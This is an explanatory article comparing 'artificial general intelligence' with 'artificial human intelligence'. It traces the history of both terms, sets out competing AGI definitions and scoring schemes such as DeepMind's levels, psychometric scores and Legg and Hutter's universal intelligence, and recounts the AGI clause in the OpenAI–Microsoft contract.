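# Artificial General Intelligence or Artificial Human Intelligence: Definitions and the Debate over Current AI

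## What do "artificial general intelligence" and "artificial human intelligence" mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine whose abilities are broad, normally about as broad as a human's. The leading AI companies say it is their goal. Artificial human intelligence (AHI) is a much rarer phrase. It is not an established technical term, and the few writers who have used it have meant different things by it. The phrase is still useful because it can name two common doubts about current AI. One is that AI systems imitate human abilities, and so are human-like without being general. The other is that much of the ability a machine shows comes from the people who built, trained or guided it.

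Asking whether a system is AGI or AHI means asking both how broad its ability is and whether that ability is human. Answering one question does not settle the other, though people sometimes assume it does.

### Why anyone needed the word "general"

The people who founded AI research in the 1950s had little use for the word, since most of them expected a thinking machine to think about more than one thing. As late as 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

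By the 1990s, however, the most striking results came from systems that did one thing extremely well, which researchers call narrow AI. The best-known example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that IBM's engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. It could not have played another game, such as draughts.

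The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" dates from the same year. Mark Gubrud, then in the physics department at the University of Maryland, wrote a paper on nanotechnology and international security, mostly about how new technologies might upset the military balance. Gubrud needed a name for the kind of AI that would matter to armies, and defined it by three features. It would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed. It would acquire general knowledge and reason with it. And it would be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Hardly anyone noticed the phrase at the time. (Gubrud has recently said that AGI is here.)

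The phrase became popular by a different route. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was looking for a title for a book about machines with broad abilities, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, published the book under that title in 2007. Histories of the term often start here. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* on jasmi.news, for instance, credits Goertzel and Legg with coining it in 2002, although Gubrud had used it earlier.

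Goertzel admitted that his definition was loose. In the passage that jasmi.news quotes, an AGI would have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve varied problems in varied settings, and learn to handle kinds of problems it knew nothing about when it was built. The last condition is the main one that rules out Deep Blue, because its engineers knew it would play chess and prepared it for nothing else.

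Goertzel's early definition concerns learning, while Gubrud's rests largely on whether a machine can stand in for a person at work. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, maintain that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that economic definitions diluted it later. They are right about Goertzel and the circle around the 2007 book, but the practical, job-replacing reading is as old as the phrase itself, since it dates to Gubrud's 1997 paper.

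People who worked in the field at the time also disagree about what the new word was for. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that researchers adopted it to get back to the field's original goal after years of work on single tasks. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany, remembers it as "a pejorative". She thinks it divided computer scientists into those doing the real work and those wasting their time, and that the supposed time-wasters went on to produce much of what later made machines more capable. Reinforcement learning supports her last point. Researchers developed this method of training by trial and error partly on games, and it is now a standard stage in building the systems that people put forward as candidates for AGI.

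"Human-level AI" is a related term for AI that matches people on some stated range of tasks, and many writers use it interchangeably with AGI. John McCarthy, who helped found the field, preferred "human-level AI". An advantage of the term is that it makes the comparison with humans explicit. The meaning of AGI, meanwhile, has changed. Mitchell observes that after robots kept failing at ordinary physical chores, definitions narrowed to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

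### The parts of a current system

Most of the argument today is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a program loosely inspired by the brain and made of many simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths. Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes these models as networks trained to mimic human language. During training, the network processes huge amounts of text and repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the connection strengths slightly to make later predictions a little better. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps.

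Training data is the material the network learns from. For a language model, most of it is human writing, such as books, web pages, computer code and forum arguments. Unlike with Deep Blue, engineers don't write rules for the model's tasks, such as composing a sonnet or finding a bug. The network learns patterns from the work of millions of people who did those things, nearly all of whom didn't know their work would be used to train a machine.

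Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks are exams written for humans. Mitchell objects that a high mark on the bar exam does not show whether a model is repeating its training data or can reason flexibly. A human who passes can probably do other things that lawyers do, but that inference is much less safe for a machine.

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies information, keeps notes, gives it tools and carries out its actions. If a model writes a program, for example, the harness runs it and feeds any error messages back so the model can try again. A good harness can raise a model's test score a great deal, so it matters who wrote the harness and how much they knew about the test.

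The boundary between harness and model also moves, because help that people first provide can later become part of the model. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which began with users instructing a model to reason step by step before answering. OpenAI later built this into its o1 model through training.

### Two senses of "artificial human intelligence"

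The doubts behind AHI need separate names, and the literature supplies none, so "likeness sense" and "source sense" will have to do.

In the likeness sense, AHI means a machine whose abilities resemble a person's, probably including the gaps. An example is a telephone assistant modeled on human conversation and so fluent that callers take it for a person. Using the term this way also implies that resembling a person is a different achievement from being able to learn anything. How much this distinction matters depends on whether human ability is itself general. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks it is not, and has called human intelligence "very specialized".

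A pocket calculator illustrates the source sense. It multiplies ten-digit numbers faster than any mathematician, but nobody thinks it is clever. People worked out the method and engineers built it into the chip, so they get the credit for the arithmetic. Someone who calls an AI system AHI in the source sense similarly believes that most of what looks like the machine's intelligence came from its designers, the writers of its training data, or whoever set up the harness and steered the work. This judgment does not automatically apply to AI systems, because an engineer can point to the part of a calculator that does the carrying and explain who designed it and why, but nobody can do that for most of what a language model does.

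The two senses are easy to confuse because a chatbot can be called human in both. A calculator is nothing like a person, yet people devised its entire method. A robot that grew up alone in a house, learning by trial and error until it behaved much as people do, would be human-like, but little of its skill would come from people.

### Who has used the phrase

Only four uses are on record, including one in a blog post and one in an undated LinkedIn article, and there is no sign of a shared usage.

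The oldest of the four is an academic proposal. *Watershed for Artificial Intelligence* (Weigang, Enamoto and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing AI into artificial human intelligence, artificial machine intelligence and artificial biological intelligence. The human branch covers robots that live with people or do their housework, and "human-like learning", which means learning from one or a few examples as a child does. The machine branch covers computation on large amounts of data, along with drones and self-driving systems. The biological branch includes robots that imitate spiders and birds. The paper uses "artificial human intelligence" in the likeness sense, as its Chinese abstract confirms with a term that means "artificial human-like intelligence".

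Weigang and colleagues did not offer AHI as a rival to AGI. They mention the popular progression from narrow to general to superhuman AI but set it aside, arguing that its boundaries are unclear and that it does not divide the discipline into branches. They put deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, in the machine branch because it needs so much data. Large language models are deep learning on an enormous scale, so this scheme would mostly place them outside AHI.

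A small experiment partly motivated the scheme. The team compared BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, with a much simpler network on two text-sorting tasks. BERT sorted 90 per cent of newsgroup posts correctly, against 87 per cent for the simple network, but on tweets about Covid-19 the simple network did better, with 71 per cent against BERT's 68. These results led the team to ask whether human intelligence could really work the way such large models do. The evidence is slight, because the second dataset had fewer than 160 tweets and the team ran BERT only once. But the experiment does show that they used the word "human" to mean the ability to learn a lot from little data.

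Steve Johnston, who writes the blog Softwarephysics, argued in a post of 23 March 2023 that AI had already passed AGI and reached superintelligence, and that people had failed to notice because their tests for AGI were so centred on humans. One such test is whether a machine could walk into a strange house and make a cup of coffee. Johnston proposed recasting AGI as AHI and defining it as "the ability to believe in things that are demonstrably false".

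This is at least half a joke. Johnston's evidence was a video of a chatbot that kept insisting it had given the keynote speech at a conference in Japan that never took place, and Johnston remarks that nothing could be more human. The chatbot resembles a human here in its failure. This works poorly as a definition, because a false statement from a language model does not establish that the model believes anything. But Johnston is making a serious criticism of the habit of treating human performance as the natural endpoint, and is unusual in ranking AHI below what machines can already do.

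Suayb Arslan, a computer engineer at Boğaziçi University in Istanbul, discussed the phrase in the most detail in *Artificial Human Intelligence* (Arslan, 2024). Arslan presented AHI as a new concept, apparently unaware of the Brazilian proposal three years earlier, and divided it into three kinds. Human-inspired AI borrows from how people think or how brains work. Human-assisted AI depends on human input, collaboration or feedback. Human-independent AI improves itself and acts without direct human involvement.

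The human-inspired kind matches the likeness sense. The human-assisted kind comes closer to the source sense than any other recorded use of the name, though Arslan's account of it shifts. The definition includes human feedback during training, but a later passage sets training aside and treats the human as a working component of the finished system. The difference matters because nearly every current model has had human feedback in training, while far fewer need a person in order to function. Including human-independent AI stretches the label further, to machines that by definition work without people. Arslan presents AHI as a tentative route towards more capable machines, not as an alternative to AGI.

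The fourth writer, Azamat Abdoullaev, does use the label against mainstream AI. In the LinkedIn article *TRUAI*, which dates from 2023 or later because it quotes an official definition from that year, Abdoullaev applies "artificial human intelligence" to the whole field as an accusation and calls its definitions and models anthropomorphic and unscientific. Abdoullaev wants a machine intelligence with no human qualities. In support, the article lists definitions of AI from governments, companies and textbooks. Some fit the charge, such as IBM's, which refers to simulating human learning and decision-making. But Google's is about systems that learn from data, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition concerns agents that perceive and act, with no mention of humans.

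Most documented uses of "AHI" are in the likeness sense. Many people argue for the idea behind the source sense, but no one is on record calling it AHI. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), for example, argues that current models carry "anthropogenic debt", because people have done much of the work of solving each problem before the model starts.

The closest wording to "artificial human intelligence" comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle and game benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its president, Greg Kamradt, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that the foundation tests models without putting "special human intelligence into a harness". The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the benchmark, similarly thinks a truly general system should not need people to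 prepare it for each new task. Chollet, the foundation's co-founder Mike Knoop, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, are not known to have used the phrase itself. A post on X could easily have been missed, but current evidence does not support attributing the phrase to any of them.

### How broad, and whose

How broad a machine's ability is and where that ability came from are independent questions. A calculator is narrow, and its ability comes from the people who designed it. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, is just as narrow, but it started from the rules alone and became stronger than any human by playing against itself. People designed its learning procedure but did not supply its strategy. A large language model is broad by any ordinary standard, since it can draft a contract, explain a rash and translate Portuguese, and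 it owes a great deal of that ability to what people wrote.

Goertzel's definition of AGI already required both varied abilities and learning that went beyond what the makers had foreseen. Later writers have tended to keep only one of these requirements. Someone who cares about breadth can therefore consider a language model close to AGI, while someone who cares about where its abilities came from can consider the same model AHI in the source sense, and the two views don't contradict each other.

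Gary Lupyan, a cognitive scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that schoolchildren who pass calculus can do something that people a few centuries ago could not. He does not think the children are smarter than their ancestors, only that humanity has accumulated more knowledge to teach them. The children, too, got their calculus from other people, yet people still count it as theirs. Anyone who uses the source sense against a language model has to explain what the child did with inherited knowledge that the model did not.

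## How do people decide whether a system counts as AGI?

To decide whether a system counts as AGI, people almost always start by comparing what it can do with what humans can do, rather than by asking where its knowledge came from. The best-known definitions differ on which humans to compare it with, which tasks to consider and how many of those tasks it must be able to do.

### Definitions that compare machines with people

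OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is attractive partly because economists already measure work and what people pay for it, so in principle somebody could check a system against a list of occupations. How the system does the work doesn't matter. But the words "highly autonomous" exclude some useful systems, such as a program that drafts excellent contracts but needs a lawyer to steer it at every step.

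The definition in OpenAI's charter leaves out abilities that have no clear economic value. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, give artistic creativity and emotional intelligence as examples, though they acknowledge that creative people sell books and emotionally intelligent people may run companies. They also object that a system produces economic value only once someone deploys it, which law or public opinion might prevent. This objection seems a little harsh, since "outperform" could mean "would outperform in a fair trial", but the charter doesn't specify.

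It is also unclear whether OpenAI's definition covers physical work such as plumbing. Morris and colleagues note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which they take as a sign that the company did not have physical work in mind. The definition tends to get weaker as people repeat it. Fortune (2025) gives it as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. That version lowers the standard from outperforming people to matching them, and it covers only cognitive tasks.

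OpenAI's benchmark GDPval comes closer than most to what the charter describes, because it draws its tasks from 44 occupations. But each task is a single assignment. *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026), in the newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that this falls short of a whole job held for months, so even a perfect score would not show that a system met OpenAI's definition.

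Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale rather than a single threshold, modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The scale has two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, the comparison is with people who are literate and fluent in the language. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance, and is classed as either narrow or general. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

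| Level | Performance needed | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | the chatbots of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | none yet |
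| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | none yet |

A system earns a general rating if it reaches the standard on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some. The chatbots of 2023 were competent at short essays and simple code, but their weakness at mathematics and factual accuracy kept them at level 1. In September 2025 the team revised the paper and renamed the fourth level, which had been "Virtuoso". They kept the 2023 examples, so the empty cells in the table don't show how the models of 2026 would rate.

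Other definitions of AGI fall far apart on the scale. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's definition to level 4, the 99th percentile, and say many others, including the one Shane Legg uses, fit best at level 2, the 50th percentile. If they are right, two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a system at level 2 or 3 was AGI. Their placement of OpenAI's definition is debatable, however. Employers often accept a cheap machine of middling skill, so machines could replace a great many workers well before level 4.

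The scale does not include a list of tasks. Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark and decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass, though they think it will be very high but short of 100 per cent, since people's abilities are uneven too. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) criticises the split between narrow and general systems and instead grades generality by how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. That seems an improvement, because a two-way split would put a system that could do all office work but no science in the same category as either Siri or a human being.

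Legg, who co-wrote the levels paper, also has a simpler definition, in which AGI is a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He now calls a threshold of this kind "minimal AGI". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, sets a higher threshold and uses AGI to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Most adults would pass Legg's test, but no single person would pass Hassabis's if "full range" includes the abilities of both the best composers and the best physicists. Both men work at DeepMind, so it is misleading to speak of a single DeepMind definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists an even stricter definition, which requires an AI to beat the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

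### Giving the machine an intelligence test

Words like "typically" leave a lot to the judge. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to replace them with a number. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's, and measures those abilities with tools from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that designs intelligence tests. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Gary Marcus, one of deep learning's best-known critics.

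One approach starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies nearly all major modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory over decades by giving people many different tests and looking for scores that rise and fall together. If people who do well on one memory test also tend to do well on certain others, psychologists treat those tests as measures of one broad ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues turned the theory into ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of an "AGI score", with 100 per cent meaning AGI. They divided each ability's points among narrower skills. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, 4 points go to working out rules from examples, 2 to logical deduction, 2 to understanding what other people believe, 1 to planning, and 1 to adapting when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". They scored two OpenAI models.

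| Ability (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
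| Long-term memory storage | keeping what it learns from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so neither total describes the AI of late 2026. The unevenness of the scores is more interesting than the totals, especially the zeros both models received for memory storage. A decent assistant could answer the questions in that category, such as what is on our grocery list or how to lay out the balance sheet under the standard we discussed this week.

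Developers can hide this gap by loading a whole codebase, or a long record of earlier exchanges, into the model's context window, the text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They think these workarounds mislead people about how general the systems are and fail on tasks that build up days or weeks of material.

One doubt about the method is that its ten abilities come from patterns in human test scores. Morris and colleagues had already warned that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in a machine. People who score well on one test tend to score well on others, so a person's result helps predict abilities that the test didn't cover. GPT-5, however, got full marks for mathematics and none for remembering things from one day to the next, a combination that would suggest a neurological problem in a person. This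 unevenness also partly supports the approach, because Hendrycks and colleagues test each ability separately and so don't have to assume that a system strong in one is strong in the others.

A more serious problem is that the total depends on what the list includes. GPT-5 gets 29 of its 57 points from general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, the subjects in which a system trained on human writing should do best. The same model would score lower on a list that gave these subjects less weight.

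Google DeepMind's newer framework has such a list. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, with Legg among the co-authors, name ten faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning
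- problem solving
- social cognition

Here, world knowledge is only one part of memory, reading comprehension is only one part of perception, and learning is a separate faculty.

The procedure has three steps. First, testers give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that it cannot have seen in training, and an independent party checks the results. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they report what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty, without combining the results into a total score. A system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the rest.

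Burnell and colleagues illustrate this with three hypothetical systems and do not score real ones, partly because the tests do not exist yet. They see large gaps in the available benchmarks for four of the ten faculties: metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Goertzel stressed one of these, the ability to learn new things, in his early definition of AGI.

The comparison group has also changed since 2023, from the "skilled adults" in *Levels of AGI* to Burnell's general sample of adults. This makes the median a much easier standard for specialist skills. A mediocre translator of Portuguese falls in the bottom half of skilled translators but would beat almost everyone in a general sample.

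### How to average a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten scores, which amounts to taking an arithmetic mean. They warn that a system could score 90 per cent with zero for memory storage and still be badly impaired, so they advise people to report the whole profile as well as the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) proposes a different way of combining the scores. An arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another, and Fourati thinks this is wrong because abilities depend on each other. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and being good at history can't replace it.

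If a system has only two scores, 100 and 0, the arithmetic mean is half their sum, which is 50, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product, which is 0. With scores of 100 and 25, the arithmetic mean is 62.5 and the geometric mean is 50. The two means are equal only when the scores are equal.

Both are members of a family called power means. To calculate one, raise each score to some power *p*, average the results, then take the *p*-th root:

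mean = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. When *p* is −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is even lower when scores are uneven and gives 40 for the scores 100 and 25. As *p* falls further, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates the mean for every *p* between −1 and 1 and averages the results. On this measure GPT-5's score falls from 58 (Fourati used the earlier total) to 24, and GPT-4's from 27 to 7.

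These lower numbers are less rigorous than they look. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be exactly 0, yet Fourati reports 16. Fourati replaces every zero with a millionth of full marks so that one missing ability does not reduce the whole score to zero. The result depends heavily on that replacement value. Using a thousandth instead would give about 31, and using a trillionth would give about 4.

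Fourati also points out that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and GPT-5 did well on other benchmarks.

A bigger difficulty is that some people would fail. Someone born deaf might score 0 for auditory processing, and so have a geometric mean of 0, but nobody would conclude that they lacked general intelligence. Fourati's argument works for abilities that most other abilities rely on, which plausibly include long-term memory but clearly don't include hearing.

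The same argument also applies within each ability, and it is hard to say where to stop. When Fourati uses the geometric mean at that level, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning drops from 70 to 19 and its score for auditory processing from 60 to nearly 0, because the model could transcribe speech but got nothing for rhythm or musical judgment. Dividing abilities more finely makes a zero more likely, for people as well as machines. Fourati has found a real fault in the arithmetic mean, but it is a better reason to publish the whole profile of scores, as Burnell and colleagues propose, than to switch to a different average.

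### What the label meant for Microsoft

For several years, a good deal of money depended on who could declare that AGI had arrived. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI described what it would license to Microsoft as "pre-AGI technologies". According to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology under the companies' agreement once AGI arrived.

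At that stage OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, and Fortune writes that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature announcement. The charter's definition was too vague to settle a commercial dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed the year before on a more concrete definition, under which AGI would arrive only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

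This makes some sense as a contract, since it protects investors until they have had their return, but very little as a definition of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent, and a highly intelligent machine that OpenAI could not charge for would not have qualified.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, along with Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would expire by 2030 in any case. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including any developed after AGI. An early verdict would therefore favor OpenAI over Microsoft. The announcement did not name the experts or give the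 definition they would apply. In February 2026, the companies said the contractual definition was unchanged.

The AGI clause is now gone. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, are capped, and are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause had ended, and The Decoder also reported its removal.

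Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, confirmed in September 2026, at the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model, that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes him calling AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks it had become a marketing term. The definition in OpenAI's charter still stands, although Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles chief executive Sam Altman published in April put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

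### One system, several verdicts

Imagine a system that writes better software than 99 per cent of professional programmers and does other desk work about as well as a typical professional. Every Monday it restarts with no record of what it did or learned the week before.

This system would be AGI under the profit test in the old Microsoft contract if it could earn OpenAI $100 billion, which a programmer that good might do. It would not be AGI by Legg's definition, because it can't remember last week's work, as people typically can. On the Hendrycks scale, it could get full marks for nine abilities and zero for memory storage, for a total of 90, which is short of AGI. The geometric mean of the same scores is 0, or 25 if Fourati's substitute value replaces the zero.

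*Levels of AGI* gives no clear answer. The system could pass as "Competent AGI" if learning is one task among many, since it needs to reach the standard only on most tasks, but it fails if learning is a condition of generality. Morris and colleagues call learning a key prerequisite, but they leave open whether a system must always pass certain tasks. OpenAI's charter is no clearer, because the verdict depends on how much valuable work can be done within a week and whether physical work counts. François Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so the excellent code would matter very little.

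The verdicts might change if engineers added a harness that kept a diary and fed it back to the system each Monday. Burnell and colleagues would test the system together with its built-in tools, though they concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the diary another contortion, a workaround that masks a missing ability. A test score won't show whether the system has learned anything or is only relying on the diary.

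Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly used published definitions to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions that also rely on task performance. It failed under DeepMind's levels, the psychometric approach and Chollet's definition. Economic definitions gave no result without evidence that AI was replacing workers, and one sceptical position rejected the yes-or-no question. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, and the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise is weak evidence about the newest models. But it does support the paper's main point that the leading attempts to measure AGI measure three different quantities.

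Melanie Mitchell reviewed the debate in *Science* in 2024 and found that researchers disagreed about whether AGI is a coherent concept. She attributed part of the dispute to differences between disciplines. People in AI often treat intelligence as a general capacity to achieve goals, while many who study human and animal minds doubt that thinking can be separated from the rest of a creature's life. Public announcements rarely take a side. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither Brockman nor Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a definition or a test when they spoke of AGI's arrival in September 2026.

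Apart from the profit test, all the definitions that judge a system by what it can do compare it with humans, whether workers, skilled adults, typical people or the well-educated. The comparison isn't essential, since Legg himself once helped write a formula for intelligence that doesn't mention people. None of these definitions considers where an ability came from. Morris and colleagues make this a principle, under the heading "capabilities, not processes", and Burnell and colleagues also measure what a system accomplishes, not how.

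The levels table has an odd exception at the bottom. Morris and colleagues put calculators at level 0, "No AI", although a calculator multiplies better than any human and so by performance alone belongs with AlphaFold at level 5. In the general column, they put Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online service that pays people to do small tasks, at level 0 too. They do not explain either choice. The most likely reason is that people worked out the calculator's method in advance and do Mechanical Turk's thinking as it happens, but the paper's principle excludes that kind of consideration.

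## Is human-level intelligence the same as general intelligence?

Using people as the standard for AGI makes most sense if human intelligence is general. Some researchers think it is not. If they are right, a machine could match a person at everything and still not be general, and "artificial human intelligence" in the likeness sense would be a more accurate name for it.

### Yampolskiy's argument that people are not general

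Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) that human-level intelligence is not the same as general intelligence. He imagines a company unveiling a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number when a customer asks it to. The company replies that its AI can't do these things because most people can't. The product would be silly, but it would fit the description "human-level".

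The argument itself goes like this, where an "agent" is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, an animal or a program:

1. An agent is general if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.
2. So an agent is not general if it cannot learn something that another agent can.
3. Machines and animals can learn some things that no human can.
4. So humans are not general.

The logic is fine, so the argument succeeds if the definition is right and if such unlearnable tasks exist.

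Yampolskiy gives little evidence that people couldn't learn the tasks he calls unlearnable. He lists things that narrow AI could already do in 2020, such as recovering a password from the sound of typing, or telling from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. But he cites no experiment in which people practised these tasks for years and failed. He suggests estimating how fast an average person could learn a task and showing that even 120 years would not be enough, but he doesn't do this for any task.

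A better example comes from Yann LeCun, whom Yampolskiy quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut one of these nerves in infancy and reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, but the brain's visual system relies on fibres from neighbouring points in the eye staying together, and the surgery would scatter them. LeCun is sure that the child would never see as well as other people. A basic neural network that connects every input to every unit would learn from scrambled pictures just as well as from normal ones, because it assumes nothing about neighbours. (The scrambling would badly hurt the kind of network that made LeCun famous, which does assume it.)

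Unlearnable tasks therefore probably exist, and the argument needs only one, so whether it succeeds depends on what "general" means. By Yampolskiy's standard, someone who could learn everything except how to talk to dolphins would not be general, and neither would anything else known to exist. He writes "general (universal)", as if the two words meant the same thing. He also describes a weaker property, "limited domain generality", or being general in some areas but not all, and grants that humans have it. If "general" means this weaker property, his argument does not show that humans lack general intelligence.

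Yampolskiy also concludes that AGI would be the same thing as superintelligence, because by definition it could learn anything learnable. He then argues that the debate over how quickly AI would go from human level to far beyond it "resolves to hard takeoff, from definitions", meaning a very fast jump. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because a definition can't make a machine improve any faster. A machine could reach human level and then take thirty years to become what he calls AGI.

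### A measure without people in it

Anyone who wants "general" to mean more than "human" needs another way to measure it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed one. They began with an informal definition, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π), added up over every environment μ in E

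- **π** (pi) is the agent. The formula describes it only by its behaviour, as the probability that it takes each possible action given everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It responds to each of the agent's actions with something to observe and a reward between 0 and 1.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
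- **V(μ, π)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- **Σ** means "add up", and **Υ** (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million, so doing well in the simpler one counts 1,024 times as much.

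One of Legg and Hutter's toy environments has two actions, up and down, and rewards the agent whenever it does the opposite of what it did last time. The rewards keep halving, so the total stays below 1. An agent that only tracks which action has brought more reward on average learns nothing useful, because neither action is better on average. An agent that also remembers its last action soon learns to alternate, and scores higher. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores lower than both. It is superb at chess, but the measure gives very little weight to environments as complicated as chess, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in any others.

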